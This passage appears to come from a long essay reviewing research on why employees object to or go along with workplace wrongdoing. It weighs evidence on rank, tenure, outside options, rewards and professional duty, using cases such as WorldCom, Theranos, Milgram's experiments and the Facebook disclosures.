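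The dissertation also contains two experiments in which rank had no effect on dissent. In one, high rank increased identification. In the other, which had about 60 participants, those with high rank rated a self-serving decision by their group as more ethical than the control group did (4.74 against 3.72 on the rating scale). They didn't rate it as more competent, so this wasn't just general goodwill towards the group. The experiments therefore better support the claim that high rank improves people's opinion of their group than the claim that it makes them less likely to object.

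### Seeing wrongdoing and reporting it

The comparison behind the 64% figure covers the whole workforce, including employees who had seen nothing to report, so it doesn't show that executives see wrongdoing and keep quiet. Kennedy's dissertation uses the same survey but separates seeing wrongdoing from reporting it. 17% of employees said they had observed illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. With each step up in rank, the odds of having seen any were 22% lower (odds ratio 0.78), but among those who had, the odds of reporting it were 16% higher (odds ratio 1.16).

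The two results fit together in a hypothetical example where 200 of 1,000 people in the lowest rank see wrongdoing and 100 report it. If each of the four steps up to the highest rank has the same effect, about 85 of 1,000 executives would see wrongdoing and about 55 would report it. The executives' odds of reporting anything would be about 48% lower, close to the published 47%. But 64% of the executives who saw wrongdoing would report it, compared with 50% of the lowest-ranked workers who saw it. Leaders' lower odds of reporting are therefore compatible with their being more willing to speak up once they see a problem.

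The higher rate among senior observers is far from certain, because it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Marcia Miceli and Janet Near's 1984 analysis of an earlier federal survey gave equivocal results on position in the hierarchy. Oelrich found no significant effect of rank on real decisions to report, and in a 2010 federal survey, adding supervisory status, tenure and education did not improve predictions of who reported. These results suggest that rank makes at most a modest difference to what observers do.

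The difference in what people see is larger. Kennedy and Anderson note that people at different ranks may see different things, and that leaders may fix a problem without reporting it. For example, an executive who learns of padded invoices can cancel the contract, but a survey about reporting would count this the same as doing nothing.

What employees counted as wrongdoing also matters. *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's own report on the survey, found that 35% of observers named waste from a badly managed programme as the most serious thing they had seen. Bribery and the theft of federal funds were the least common answers. Sixty-three percent said the activity took place outside their own workgroup, where, the board pointed out, they might not have known the reasons for a decision. Some complained that hiring women and minorities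 was wasteful. A clerk may think a programme is badly run while the executive who runs it disagrees, and sometimes the clerk is wrong.

The survey also didn't measure identification, so Kennedy instead used whether employees thought they had been treated fairly in promotions, awards, training and job assignments. Employees who thought so were less likely to report seeing wrongdoing, and controlling for this roughly halved the link between higher rank and seeing less of it. But people who have won several promotions have an obvious reason to think promotions are fair, whether or not they identify with the agency. The survey shows that senior people report seeing less wrongdoing, but not how much of this is because they fail to recognize it and how much is because their jobs expose them to different things.

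In the experiment, by contrast, everyone read the same messages and knew that the group was planning to lie. High rank reduced dissent there, whereas in the survey, higher-ranking observers were more likely to report what they saw. Both results can be right, because the survey's observers had already decided that what they saw was illegal or wasteful, while the experiment included people who knew all the facts and saw nothing wrong. If high rank makes people less likely to judge a practice wrong, but freer to act once they do, it will lower resistance among everyone who knows the facts and raise it among those who call themselves observers. The first group is more relevant for comparing resisters with complying peers.

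Senior observers might speak up more partly because they worry less about reprisals. In Kennedy's analysis, they placed slightly less importance on protection from reprisals, and the effect of rank on reporting was no longer significant once she took this into account. The fear was reasonable, since 37% of those who had reported something told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that they had then experienced or been threatened with reprisals. But observers who stayed silent more often said they thought nothing would be done (59%) than that they feared reprisal (33%). Senior people may also have had less reason to expect inaction, because they could more easily get someone to act.

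### When loyal members object

Identifying strongly with a group can also lead people to speak up. In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the *normative conflict model*, in which strongly identified members dissent when they believe the group is harming itself. They care what happens to the group and will accept discomfort or worse to change what it does. People who identify weakly have less reason to object, and can stay quiet or leave. In later experiments, Packer and Alison Chasteen found that strongly identified members became more willing to voice disagreement when they thought about how a norm might hurt the group as a whole.

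Kennedy and Anderson mainly describe how people judge a practice, while Packer describes what people do after judging it harmful. A loyal executive could therefore be slower than a disaffected temp to recognise a fraud, yet more determined to stop it. This would also explain why senior people in the federal survey saw less wrongdoing but were, if anything, more likely to report it when they did.

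The two accounts disagree about which employees a company should listen to. Kennedy advises leaders to ask people who don't really identify with the organisation, including some who seem unsure they want to be there, because they often see ethical problems more clearly. Packer's model suggests that such people may notice a problem but say nothing unless asked. Kennedy partly allows for this by advising leaders to seek out their views rather than wait for complaints. She also suggests that leaders keep a journal as they are promoted, so they can check what troubled them about the company when they were junior.

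Loyal members have a reason to object when wrongdoing threatens the company itself, such as a safety defect that will ruin the company when it becomes public or a product launch that is likely to fail. Gangakhedkar and Rosendorff both warned Holmes before the Theranos launch, when a warning could still have protected the company as well as its patients. But a fraud that is making the company rich at its customers' expense doesn't clearly harm the company until someone exposes it. A loyal member who recognises the wrong may see the person threatening to expose it as the real danger to the company. Packer's model therefore gives little reason to expect loyalty to make members object when the company profits from harming outsiders.

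### How colleagues treat a junior objector

Rank also affects what happens after someone objects. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, studied how people respond to a colleague who objects to an ethically questionable practice. Earlier research had found that people who went along with a practice tend to see the objector as less warm, because the objection makes them look bad for complying. Wellman and colleagues added a second explanation, based on what people expect of each rank. People expect managers to be confident and assertive, so a manager who objects is acting as expected. They expect junior staff to carry out instructions, so a junior employee who objects seems to be pursuing a personal agenda and disrupting everyone's work.

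Three experiments tested this. In the first, working adults recalled a time when they had failed to act on a co-worker's questionable behaviour, then described another colleague who either had or hadn't objected to it. They saw objectors as less warm than people who complied, but the difference was smaller when the objector had more formal authority. In the second, someone refused to take part in an online hiring task with racist and sexist undertones. In the third, held in a laboratory, a member of a virtual team refused to complete a case analysis because of concerns about child labour. In both the second and third experiments, participants who found the objector less warm were more willing to punish them socially, for example by being unfriendly or pressuring them. The second measured only their intentions, but participants in the third actually punished the objector.

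Wellman and colleagues' results help explain why junior staff might keep quiet about something they clearly see is wrong. A junior employee who objects can lose coworkers' goodwill even when the facts support the objection, while a manager who says the same thing loses less. This loss of goodwill is separate from formal retaliation, so a rule against firing whistleblowers does little to reduce it. The experiments don't show how many people this deters, because they measured how others react to an objection, not who decides to make one.

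Junior and senior people therefore face different obstacles. A junior employee may recognise the wrong but risk more by objecting. A senior one could object more safely but may no longer see anything wrong, which is Kennedy's explanation for why some unethical practices last. If she is right, better protection for whistleblowers would mostly help junior employees, because it would do little to prompt an objection from a vice-president who sincerely believes the numbers are fine.

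### Rank and role at WorldCom

Cynthia Cooper, a vice-president at the American telephone company WorldCom, is one of the best-known senior resisters. She ran internal audit, the department that checks a company's own operations and controls. In spring 2002 her team began examining WorldCom's capital spending. The company had been paying other telephone companies to use their networks, an ordinary running cost, but recording billions of dollars of those payments as long-term investments. This spread the cost over many years and made WorldCom look far more profitable than it was.

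Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She reported to him, but she continued the audit and took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee. That June the company fired Sullivan and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion in expenses. It filed for bankruptcy in July, and investigators later put the total fraud at about $11 billion.

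At WorldCom, an employee's department was a better guide than rank to whether they resisted. Cooper's rank did help, because she could speak to the head of the audit committee, who had reason to take a vice-president seriously. But Sullivan, who directed the fraud, outranked her, and David Myers, the controller, was also senior and went along with it. Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, who held lower positions in accounting, objected to an early request to change the books and considered resigning, but they stayed and made the entries. Sullivan, Myers, Vinson and Normand all pleaded guilty. In the audit team, people well below Cooper also resisted. Gene Morse, one of her auditors, searched the accounting system and found key entries, and Glyn Smith, a manager who worked for her, helped lead the investigation.

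An auditor's role might make resistance easier for several reasons. Cooper's team had permission to ask questions that would have seemed hostile from anyone else, and because they hadn't made the false entries, they could expose the entries without confessing to anything. Their job also gave them a reason to treat a missing document as a problem, whereas a busy accountant might assume that someone more senior had it. If Wellman and colleagues are right that people object to behaviour that doesn't fit someone's position, an auditor who finds fault should also meet less resentment than an accountant who does, though their experiments compared levels of authority, not kinds of job.

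Part of the difference may come from the kind of person who chooses to work in audit, though we can't tell how much from one company. Cooper also did more than her role required. Her department mostly reviewed how efficiently WorldCom operated, but she also examined the financial statements, which the outside accounting firm Arthur Andersen was responsible for auditing and had approved.

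## Do newcomers see and refuse what long-serving staff accept?

Cheung and Shultz were new to Theranos when they objected, which probably helped. A newcomer still compares the workplace with outside standards, such as those from a previous job or a university course. Mark Pandori, for instance, judged the Edison against laboratory equipment he already knew. A technician who has only worked with the Edison can't make that comparison, and one who has watched it fail for three years may no longer notice the failures.

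Newcomers have also taken little part in the wrongdoing. A clerk who has signed 200 false inspection sheets can't easily object to the next one without admitting to the first 200, whereas a clerk in her second week has nothing to confess. She also has less to lose, because she has no old friends in the office and hasn't spent years waiting for a promotion.

But a newcomer who sees something odd may conclude that she doesn't understand the job yet, and she will often be right. In *Medical residents’ perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, an interview study, most residents said that inexperience or a lack of confidence made it hard to speak up when more experienced clinicians were leading a decision. New employees may also not know whom to tell, and most have little formal power. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, a study of callers to a British advice line, Vandekerckhove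 and Phillips concluded that whistleblowers' formal power seems to determine which recipients they consider realistic.

### Why it may be easier to refuse early

Staying in a job can also change people, because each act of compliance may make the next one easier. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one, even when a different person asked. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. An accountant who has moved one expense into the wrong month may struggle to explain why moving two would be worse.

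Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s look like an extreme case of gradual escalation. Each participant, the "teacher", was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum. In 1981 Stephen Gilbert suggested that people continued partly because the steps were small, since someone who has just given 135 volts has little reason to refuse to give 150. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński) describes this explanation as plausible but notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it empirically.

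Dominic Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008), a meta-analysis of eight versions, found that participants in all eight were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Small steps alone don't explain why this step stood out. Overall obedience ranged from 30% to 65%, and the less obedient versions had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other point. The learner's cries of pain grew worse as the voltage rose, but this wasn't associated with more refusals. Packer suggests that those who refused thought the learner's right to stop overrode the experimenter's orders.

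*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) reports that 79% of the participants who went past 150 volts continued to 450. Selection must be part of the reason. The people most inclined to refuse had already stopped, so those who remained would have been more obedient on average even if giving the shock had not changed them.

*Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm* (Navarick, 2012) describes a Dutch experiment that found a similar pattern in a task closer to office work. In 1986 Meeus and Raaijmakers asked participants to give a job applicant a test and make 15 scripted, disparaging remarks that could cause the applicant to fail. After the eighth remark, the applicant, who was an actor, asked them to stop for the first time. About 92% of participants made all 15 remarks when the experimenter was in the room, but only 36% did when the experimenter was absent. Everyone who stopped in the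 experimenter's absence did so between the eighth and twelfth remarks.

These results suggest that someone who has complied for months is unlikely to stop just because the practice gets gradually worse. A change in the kind of wrong might stop them, as the learner's first request did for some of Milgram's participants. At Theranos, that change came when the company began testing patients, which made Cheung object to failures she had put up with in research. Gangakhedkar had worked there for eight years, but she was as new to the wrongdoing as Cheung because she had never before had to approve tests for a public launch. Time at the company may matter less than how often a person has gone along with the particular practice.

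### Does an early objection lead to refusal?

Modigliani and Rochat (1995), whose study Navarick also describes, analysed recordings from a version of the obedience experiment that Milgram ran in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no apparent link to Yale University. They sorted participants' comments into six levels of opposition to the experimenter. The earlier someone made a comment at one of the three strongest levels, the more likely they were to stop eventually.

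The sociologist Matthew Hollander later transcribed recordings of 117 participants from several versions of the experiment. The Psychologist reports that 98% of the participants who defied the experimenter had tried to stop, which is close to true by definition, but so had 19% of those who obeyed to the end. UW-Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'* reports that defiant participants also resisted earlier and in more varied ways.

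The recordings can't show that objecting early makes a person more likely to refuse later, since people who protest at 75 volts may be those who would have stopped anyway. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, came closer to testing this by randomly assigning students at the University of Palermo to different conditions. In one condition, a professor who thought a colleague might hinder his career first asked the student to testify falsely that she had defamed him. Nearly everyone refused. Another experimenter then asked the student to write a message promoting a harmful sensory deprivation study, much as in the 2012 experiment. Of these students, 42% refused the second request, compared with 21% of those who received only that request.

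The researchers left out five students who had agreed to lie for the professor, but counting all five as obedient would lower the 42% only to 40%. Students who had refused once may have wanted to be consistent, or the professor's request may have put them on their guard. The experiment also didn't test the effect of complying first, which is more relevant to an employee who has already been signing false reports.

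People sometimes refuse late. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment by Slater and colleagues, a simulated learner first asked to leave after the ninth of 20 shocks. Among participants who could see and hear the learner, only one left at that point, while five left between the sixteenth and nineteenth shocks. Navarick thinks stress built up too slowly for most participants to leave at the usual point. If so, an employee who has complied for a long time may be slowly becoming more likely to stop, although colleagues would see no sign of it.

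A much graver case comes from July 1942, when a German reserve police battalion shot at least 1,500 Jewish civilians at Józefów in Poland. Beforehand, the commander offered to excuse the older men, and only 10 to 12 of almost 500 accepted. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that between a tenth and a fifth of those assigned to shoot dropped out before the end, most of them very early. Navarick reports no withdrawals after Józefów. The men may have become used to killing, but the commanders also changed the procedure at the next massacre, at Lomazy, to reduce refusals.

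These cases are only a rough guide to behavior in an office. Participants in a laboratory session have no time to sleep on a decision or ask a friend, whereas an employee has months to do both. But an employee who complies during those months also has more wrongdoing to admit to. Compliance may also be less wholehearted than it looks. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants who seemed to obey broke the rules of the study most of the time.

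### How groups receive a newcomer's criticism

A newcomer's objection is less likely to persuade people than the same objection from a long-serving colleague. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues asked 200 health professionals about a criticism of their hospital. Half believed the critic had worked there for three weeks, and half believed it was 18 years. The criticism was identical, but participants gave it less weight when they thought it came from the newcomer, according to The Grocer.

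That could be sensible, since three weeks is not long enough to understand a hospital. In an experiment published in June 2026 and described by Silicon Canals, Sydney Phlegar and colleagues largely removed this excuse by giving one person information the group clearly needed. Two strangers chatted online for five minutes while a third watched a nature video. The three then had ten minutes to choose the best of four applicants for a pilot's job. Everyone received notes that made one applicant look weakest, but one member had extra facts showing this applicant was the best.

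Across 370 teams, 28.7% chose the right applicant when one of the original pair had the extra facts, but only 15% did when the newcomer had them. The researchers also told members, at random, that they had scored well or badly on a test of insight into people. Teams did somewhat better when the person with the facts supposedly had a high score (23.5% against 16%), but the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect. Five minutes of chat made a clearer difference than a supposed talent for judging people. Nobody on these teams had anything to hide, so colleagues taking part in a fraud would probably be even less receptive to a newcomer.

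Newcomers may also lack a record of loyalty. *Responses to within‐group criticism* (2007) found that people who identified strongly with a group reacted to a fellow member's comments partly according to whether that member had followed the group's norms. Participants were most sensitive to comments, even praise, from members who had broken the norms, partly because they doubted how much those members identified with the group. A newcomer hasn't broken any norms but hasn't had time to show commitment to them either.

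These experiments show that a new employee has good reason to expect colleagues to ignore her, but none of them measured whether newcomers decide to speak up.

### Length of service among people who report

Newcomers who observe wrongdoing do not appear to report it more often than long-serving staff. The 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found a weak link between longer tenure and having reported. But long-serving staff tend to be older and more senior, so tenure may not be the cause. Neither Oelrich's survey, which examined tenure alongside age and rank, nor the 2010 federal survey found that tenure helped predict who reported.

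Newness may still have an effect. Most reports are internal, and long service should help with those, because an experienced employee knows whom to approach and is more likely to be heard. That advantage could offset any clearer view a newcomer has of the wrongdoing. These analyses also begin with people who already believed they had seen wrongdoing, so they can't show whether newcomers are quicker to notice it.

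*Whistleblowing* (2013), by the charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, studied 1,000 callers to the charity's advice line and found that 39% of the whistleblowers had less than two years' service. That figure alone doesn't show whether newer employees are more likely to report, because the answer depends partly on how many employees are new. If a quarter of British employees had less than two years' service, newcomers would appear among the whistleblowers at nearly twice the rate of everyone else, but if 39% did, there would be no difference. An advice line also attracts people who are unsure how to raise a concern, and newcomers are more likely to be unsure.

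Better evidence links short service to reporting outside the organisation. Dworkin and Baucus (1998), in *Internal vs. external whistleblowers*, analysed 33 cases in which employers had wrongfully fired someone for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had reported externally had shorter service than those who had reported internally. They also had stronger evidence of wrongdoing and changed their organisations' practices more often, but suffered more extensive retaliation.

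A newcomer may report outside the company because she has no trusted manager to approach and less loyalty to the company. But strong evidence could also explain the choice, since a regulator is more likely to act on documents than on a suspicion. With only 33 cases, it would be hard to separate the two explanations. The sample also contains no one who stayed silent and no one who reported and kept their job, so it can show which route these reporters took but not whether newcomers are more likely to report at all.

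Newness therefore probably helps people notice wrongdoing, though the direct evidence for this is thin, and there is little sign that it makes them more likely to object inside the company. It probably affects action most clearly by making it easier to leave. Someone with little invested in a job loses little by resigning, and can do so without accusing anyone. That could matter a great deal if people comply partly to avoid a confrontation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis of Milgram's experiments that supports this. On average, 11% of participants continued to the end in versions where they could stop without directly confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% where they had to confront him.

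Cheung and Shultz both objected inside Theranos before they left, but many newcomers who are troubled by what they see may find another job without objecting. The long-serving staff would then increasingly be people who could accept the practice. A survey of those who remain would seem to show that employees learn to tolerate it over time, even if none of them had changed their minds.

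## Do outside ties and the means to leave make refusal easier?

An employee who can easily find other work has less to fear from losing her job, so she might be more willing to object than a colleague with debts and no savings. But she can also leave more easily without objecting, as some troubled newcomers probably do. Whether an outside tie leads an employee to resist or only to resign depends partly on the kind of tie.

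An employee's *outside option* is the money and job offers she could fall back on if she left or lost her job. It matters mainly when she weighs the consequences of reporting. Belonging to a profession with its own duties and licence can affect earlier parts of the decision. An accountant or a nurse has a standard that her employer didn't write and is answerable for her own work, so she can less easily assume that a problem is someone else's. Friends and family outside the company can tell her whether a practice sounds normal and support her if colleagues turn away, but they can also urge her to keep quiet, as Tyler Shultz's parents did. Access to a journalist, lawyer or official mainly affects her choice of response, because she can still go to them if a manager refuses to listen.

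Outside ties and the means to leave often occur together. A senior doctor may have savings, a licence, friends at other hospitals and a lawyer in the family, so one doctor's refusal can't show which of these mattered.

### A business to go home to

Heinz Buchmann, a reserve lieutenant in the German police battalion that carried out the Józefów massacre, said he could refuse partly because he had a livelihood elsewhere. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men*, Buchmann learned of the plan the evening before, said he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and asked for another task. The battalion's adjutant put him in charge of escorting the men selected for forced labour. Buchmann told investigators in the 1960s that promotion had not mattered much to him because he had a prosperous business at home. By contrast, two of the company commanders were young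 career policemen who wanted to get ahead.

In the same testimony, Buchmann also said that he had known many Jews through his business and that he thought dealing with people abroad had given him a broader view of things. Those reasons concern how he judged the killing, not what he risked by refusing. He was also explaining himself some twenty years later to people investigating the battalion's crimes. Not caring about promotion may have helped him refuse, but most of the battalion's men were reservists with no police career to protect, and the great majority of those assigned to shoot still did so.

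### When losing a job costs less

Economists test whether the cost of losing a job affects reporting by looking for events that change that cost but not the workers or the workplace. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income a worker loses if fired in retaliation. After such increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect appeared mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely, as we would expect if employees had been keeping quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

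This design depends on nothing else that affects complaints changing along with the benefits. If a government raised benefits just as unions were gaining strength, the unions might account for the complaints. The stronger effect in firms prone to retaliation makes this explanation less likely, though unions might also concentrate on those firms.

Cutting unemployment benefits seems to make victims of workplace harassment less likely to complain. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied North Carolina, which cut its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20 because its unemployment fund was close to insolvency. Unreported harassment can't be counted directly, so they looked at the complaints victims filed. They reasoned that if losing a job becomes more costly, victims will put up with more before complaining,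 and the remaining complaints will be stronger on average. Relative to other states, the share of complaints that the responsible federal agency judged to have merit rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30%. This implies that victims reported less of the harassment they experienced, provided the harassment itself hadn't become worse.

Harassment complaints mostly come from victims, who have their own reasons to want the conduct to stop. An employee who sees her company cheating strangers may respond less to the same change in benefits. Complaints about unsafe machinery fall in between, since the person complaining may be the next one hurt.

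Unemployment benefits also differ from most other outside options. In the United States, they generally go to people whose employers dismiss them, and usually not to people who resign without a good reason. Higher benefits therefore reduce the financial risk of speaking up and getting fired, but do little for someone who wants to leave without objecting. A job offer from a competitor reduces the financial risk of either choice. The benefit studies give good reason to think that fear of losing income keeps people quiet, but they don't show whether an engineer with three job offers will object or just accept one of them.

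Laws against retaliatory firing also reduce the risk of speaking up, without making it easier to leave. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied US states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the laws account for 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. But this doesn't show that more workers spoke up, because some employers may have expected complaints and fixed hazards before anyone made one.

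### When the company's shares reward silence

How easily an employee can leave also depends on what she would give up. Companies often pay staff partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. Someone with 1,000 options at $10 can make $20,000 while the shares trade at $30, but nothing if a scandal pushes the price to $8. If the company is inflating its profits, staff who hold options have a financial interest in nobody finding out.

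*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined stock options granted to ordinary staff at companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The researchers compared these companies with others that nobody had accused, and with the same companies in other years. The second comparison controls for anything about a company that stays constant, such as its industry.

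While they were misreporting, companies granted staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies, according to a summary by the lawyer Cydney Posner that drew partly on press reports (Posner 2016). The misreporting companies' grants had averaged 2.17% beforehand and fell to 1.67% after the misreporting came out. Among these companies, those where no employee blew the whistle had granted 2.44%, compared with 1.37% at those where an employee did.

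Call and colleagues think managers may have used stock options to discourage whistleblowing, but they call their evidence circumstantial because they couldn't observe why any employee stayed silent. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan agrees that the evidence is circumstantial and finds the results puzzling in several respects. A fast-growing company might grant more options and be more tempted to exaggerate its profits, without its managers connecting the two. Employees with many options may also think better of the company and so overlook its misconduct.

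Stock options could keep employees quiet even if no manager intended that. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that insiders who profited from misconduct were less likely to report it than insiders it harmed. Someone paid largely in shares, as many employees of AI companies are, can be rich on paper and still depend heavily on her employer. If she keeps the shares when she leaves, she has a reason to stay silent afterwards too.

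### Who exposes large frauds?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits and excluded those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. In some cases, the company's own board or managers did. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%.

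The 17% is a share of frauds, not of employees. Dyck and colleagues say that few if any frauds can go ahead without several employees knowing, and often helping. Since one report was enough to attribute a case to employees, the share of informed employees who spoke up must have been far lower. The 17% could also understate employees' role, because the researchers credited whoever started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. For Enron they credited a newspaper, but the reporter may have had a secret source inside the company.

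More than a third of the employee whistleblowers concealed their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% (about 14 of 17) said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many also had to move to another industry, and often to another town. Some of the 17 had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether these employees had lost their jobs for complaining internally or had gone public in revenge for losing them.

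In one sample of corporate frauds, employees exposed 41% of those in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The likely reason is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often bring such a suit. Three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years.

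Health care might also differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees reported more in regulated industries generally. They also considered whether health care companies have flatter hierarchies, which would let ordinary staff see more of what executives do, but accounting for this didn't remove the gap. Neither check measures whether health care staff feel a stronger duty, for instance to patients.

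Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They used appeals-court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive under the Act. Judges made those decisions, so their timing didn't depend on how brave a company's employees were. Whistleblowers then filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger percentage of them, so the additional cases do not seem to have been weak.

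Employees get a reward only if they report wrongdoing, so it gives both well-off and poorer employees a reason to report. Savings can pay for a lawsuit, but they can also pay for leaving quietly. The success of rewards therefore shows that money can prompt people to report, but not that people who already have money report more.

Whistleblowers may also have better prospects than Dyck and colleagues' cases suggest. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to trace up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, the law firm Constantine Cannon's summary of the research, reports that most whistleblowers suffered some retaliation but then found equivalent or better jobs, perhaps on slightly lower incomes. People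 with poor prospects may never have sued. Still, employees who think of famous whistleblowers' ruined careers may underestimate their own job prospects elsewhere.

### What a professional duty adds

A licensed professional can lose the right to practise for taking part in wrongdoing, a risk that unlicensed colleagues don't face. She may also have a professional duty to report it. Schmolke and Utikal's experiment suggests that such a duty can increase reporting even without a penalty. Participants were more likely to report misconduct when they were simply told to, although fines for staying silent had the largest effect.

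External auditors have a professional duty to the public, a licence and access to the accounts, yet they exposed only about 10% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The companies they audit also pay them. Half of the auditing firms that exposed a fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15% of those that audited a fraudulent company and didn't expose it. The firms that exposed a fraud didn't gain significantly more new clients to make up for the loss.

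In October 2002 a new American auditing standard gave accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud. The share of frauds exposed by auditors afterwards rose from 6% to 24%. The clearer duty may have contributed, but so may fear, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed after the Enron scandal and Congress had tightened the rules on auditors. There were only about 16 auditor cases in the whole period, so a few more or fewer would change the percentages considerably.

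A profession can also give someone a reason to stay. Adam Rosendorff's medical background may have helped him see that Theranos's tests were not ready. It may also have kept him there after he warned Holmes, because a doctor may believe patients are safer if he stays to check their results.

### What outsiders will think

The approval of people outside the company can also influence an employee. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested this with 324 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, while others played members of the public. Each firm first did tasks together to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law to earn extra money for everyone in the firm, but this cost each of the six members of the public the equivalent of $1. Employees stated in advance whether they would report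 a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

Across sessions, Butler and colleagues varied whether an employee who reported received a $5 reward (leaving her $2.50 better off), whether members of the public could send her a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money. The table gives the percentage of employees willing to report.

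| Did the public know it was harmed? | Reward | Public couldn't respond | Public could send faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 21% | 6% |
| No | $5 | 61% | 31% |
| Yes | None | 25% | 22% |
| Yes | $5 | 19% | 55% |

Rewards increased reporting in three of the four comparisons, and the exception is hard to explain. When employees were rewarded for reporting, the prospect of an approving or disapproving message from the public roughly halved reporting if the public didn't know about the harm, and nearly tripled it if the public did. Employees apparently expected people who understood the harm to approve and people who didn't to see them as disloyal. The public was more likely to send approving messages to employees who had received a reward. The public's judgement affected left-leaning participants, while right-leaning ones seemed to respond only to money.

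Because the researchers set these conditions themselves, they could separate the effects of money and approval, which studies of real companies can't do. But each percentage rests on only 14 to 28 employees, and a stranger's frown matters much less than a friend's contempt. The result still suggests why having friends outside the company might not be enough. Friends who understand the harm a falsified safety test could do may encourage an employee to report it, but friends who know only that she could ruin a good career over some paperwork will probably advise her to drop it.

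### Knowing whom to call

Employees who are ready to report may not know where to go. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that a regulator will investigate. A lawyer can help with both problems and explain which documents an employee may lawfully take. Erika Cheung had left Theranos months before a reporter called and gave her somewhere to take her concerns.

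A reporter also contacted Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, in late 2020. She copied thousands of pages of internal research on the harm the company's products might be doing. In spring 2021, around the time she left the company, she approached Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation. By the time she gave her name on television that October, its lawyers were representing her and had helped her file complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a newspaper had published a series based on the documents.

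Haugen also had money. She told the New York Times that she would be fine for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. That sounds more like a lucky investment than savings set aside for whistleblowing, but it meant she didn't need another employer straight away. The lawyers, however, were clearly preparation. They made disclosure less risky and gave her a more orderly way to disclose than sending a box of documents to a newsroom.

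### Why people with good options stay silent

Many of Haugen's colleagues could have afforded to do the same. Facebook paid its engineers and product managers very well, other technology companies wanted to hire them, and many could read the same research on the company's internal network. Hardly any took it to a regulator. Some had objected internally. Some presumably thought the research less damning than Haugen did, or believed they could do more good by staying, and savings don't change either judgement.

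Savings also do not help an employee who expects a report to achieve nothing. Among US federal employees, that expectation was a more common reason for silence than fear of reprisal. Even in the Butler experiment's most favourable condition, where reporting earned money and nobody faced retaliation, 39% of employees were unwilling to report.

The means to leave also make a quiet resignation more attractive to a troubled employee. Dyck and colleagues conclude that an employee who wants to protect her reputation should change jobs as soon as possible without blowing the whistle. They found one exception, the newly appointed chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG, who resigned after a few months while forcing the company to reveal its misdeeds. But he was in charge, and they saw no subordinate do anything similar to protect a reputation.

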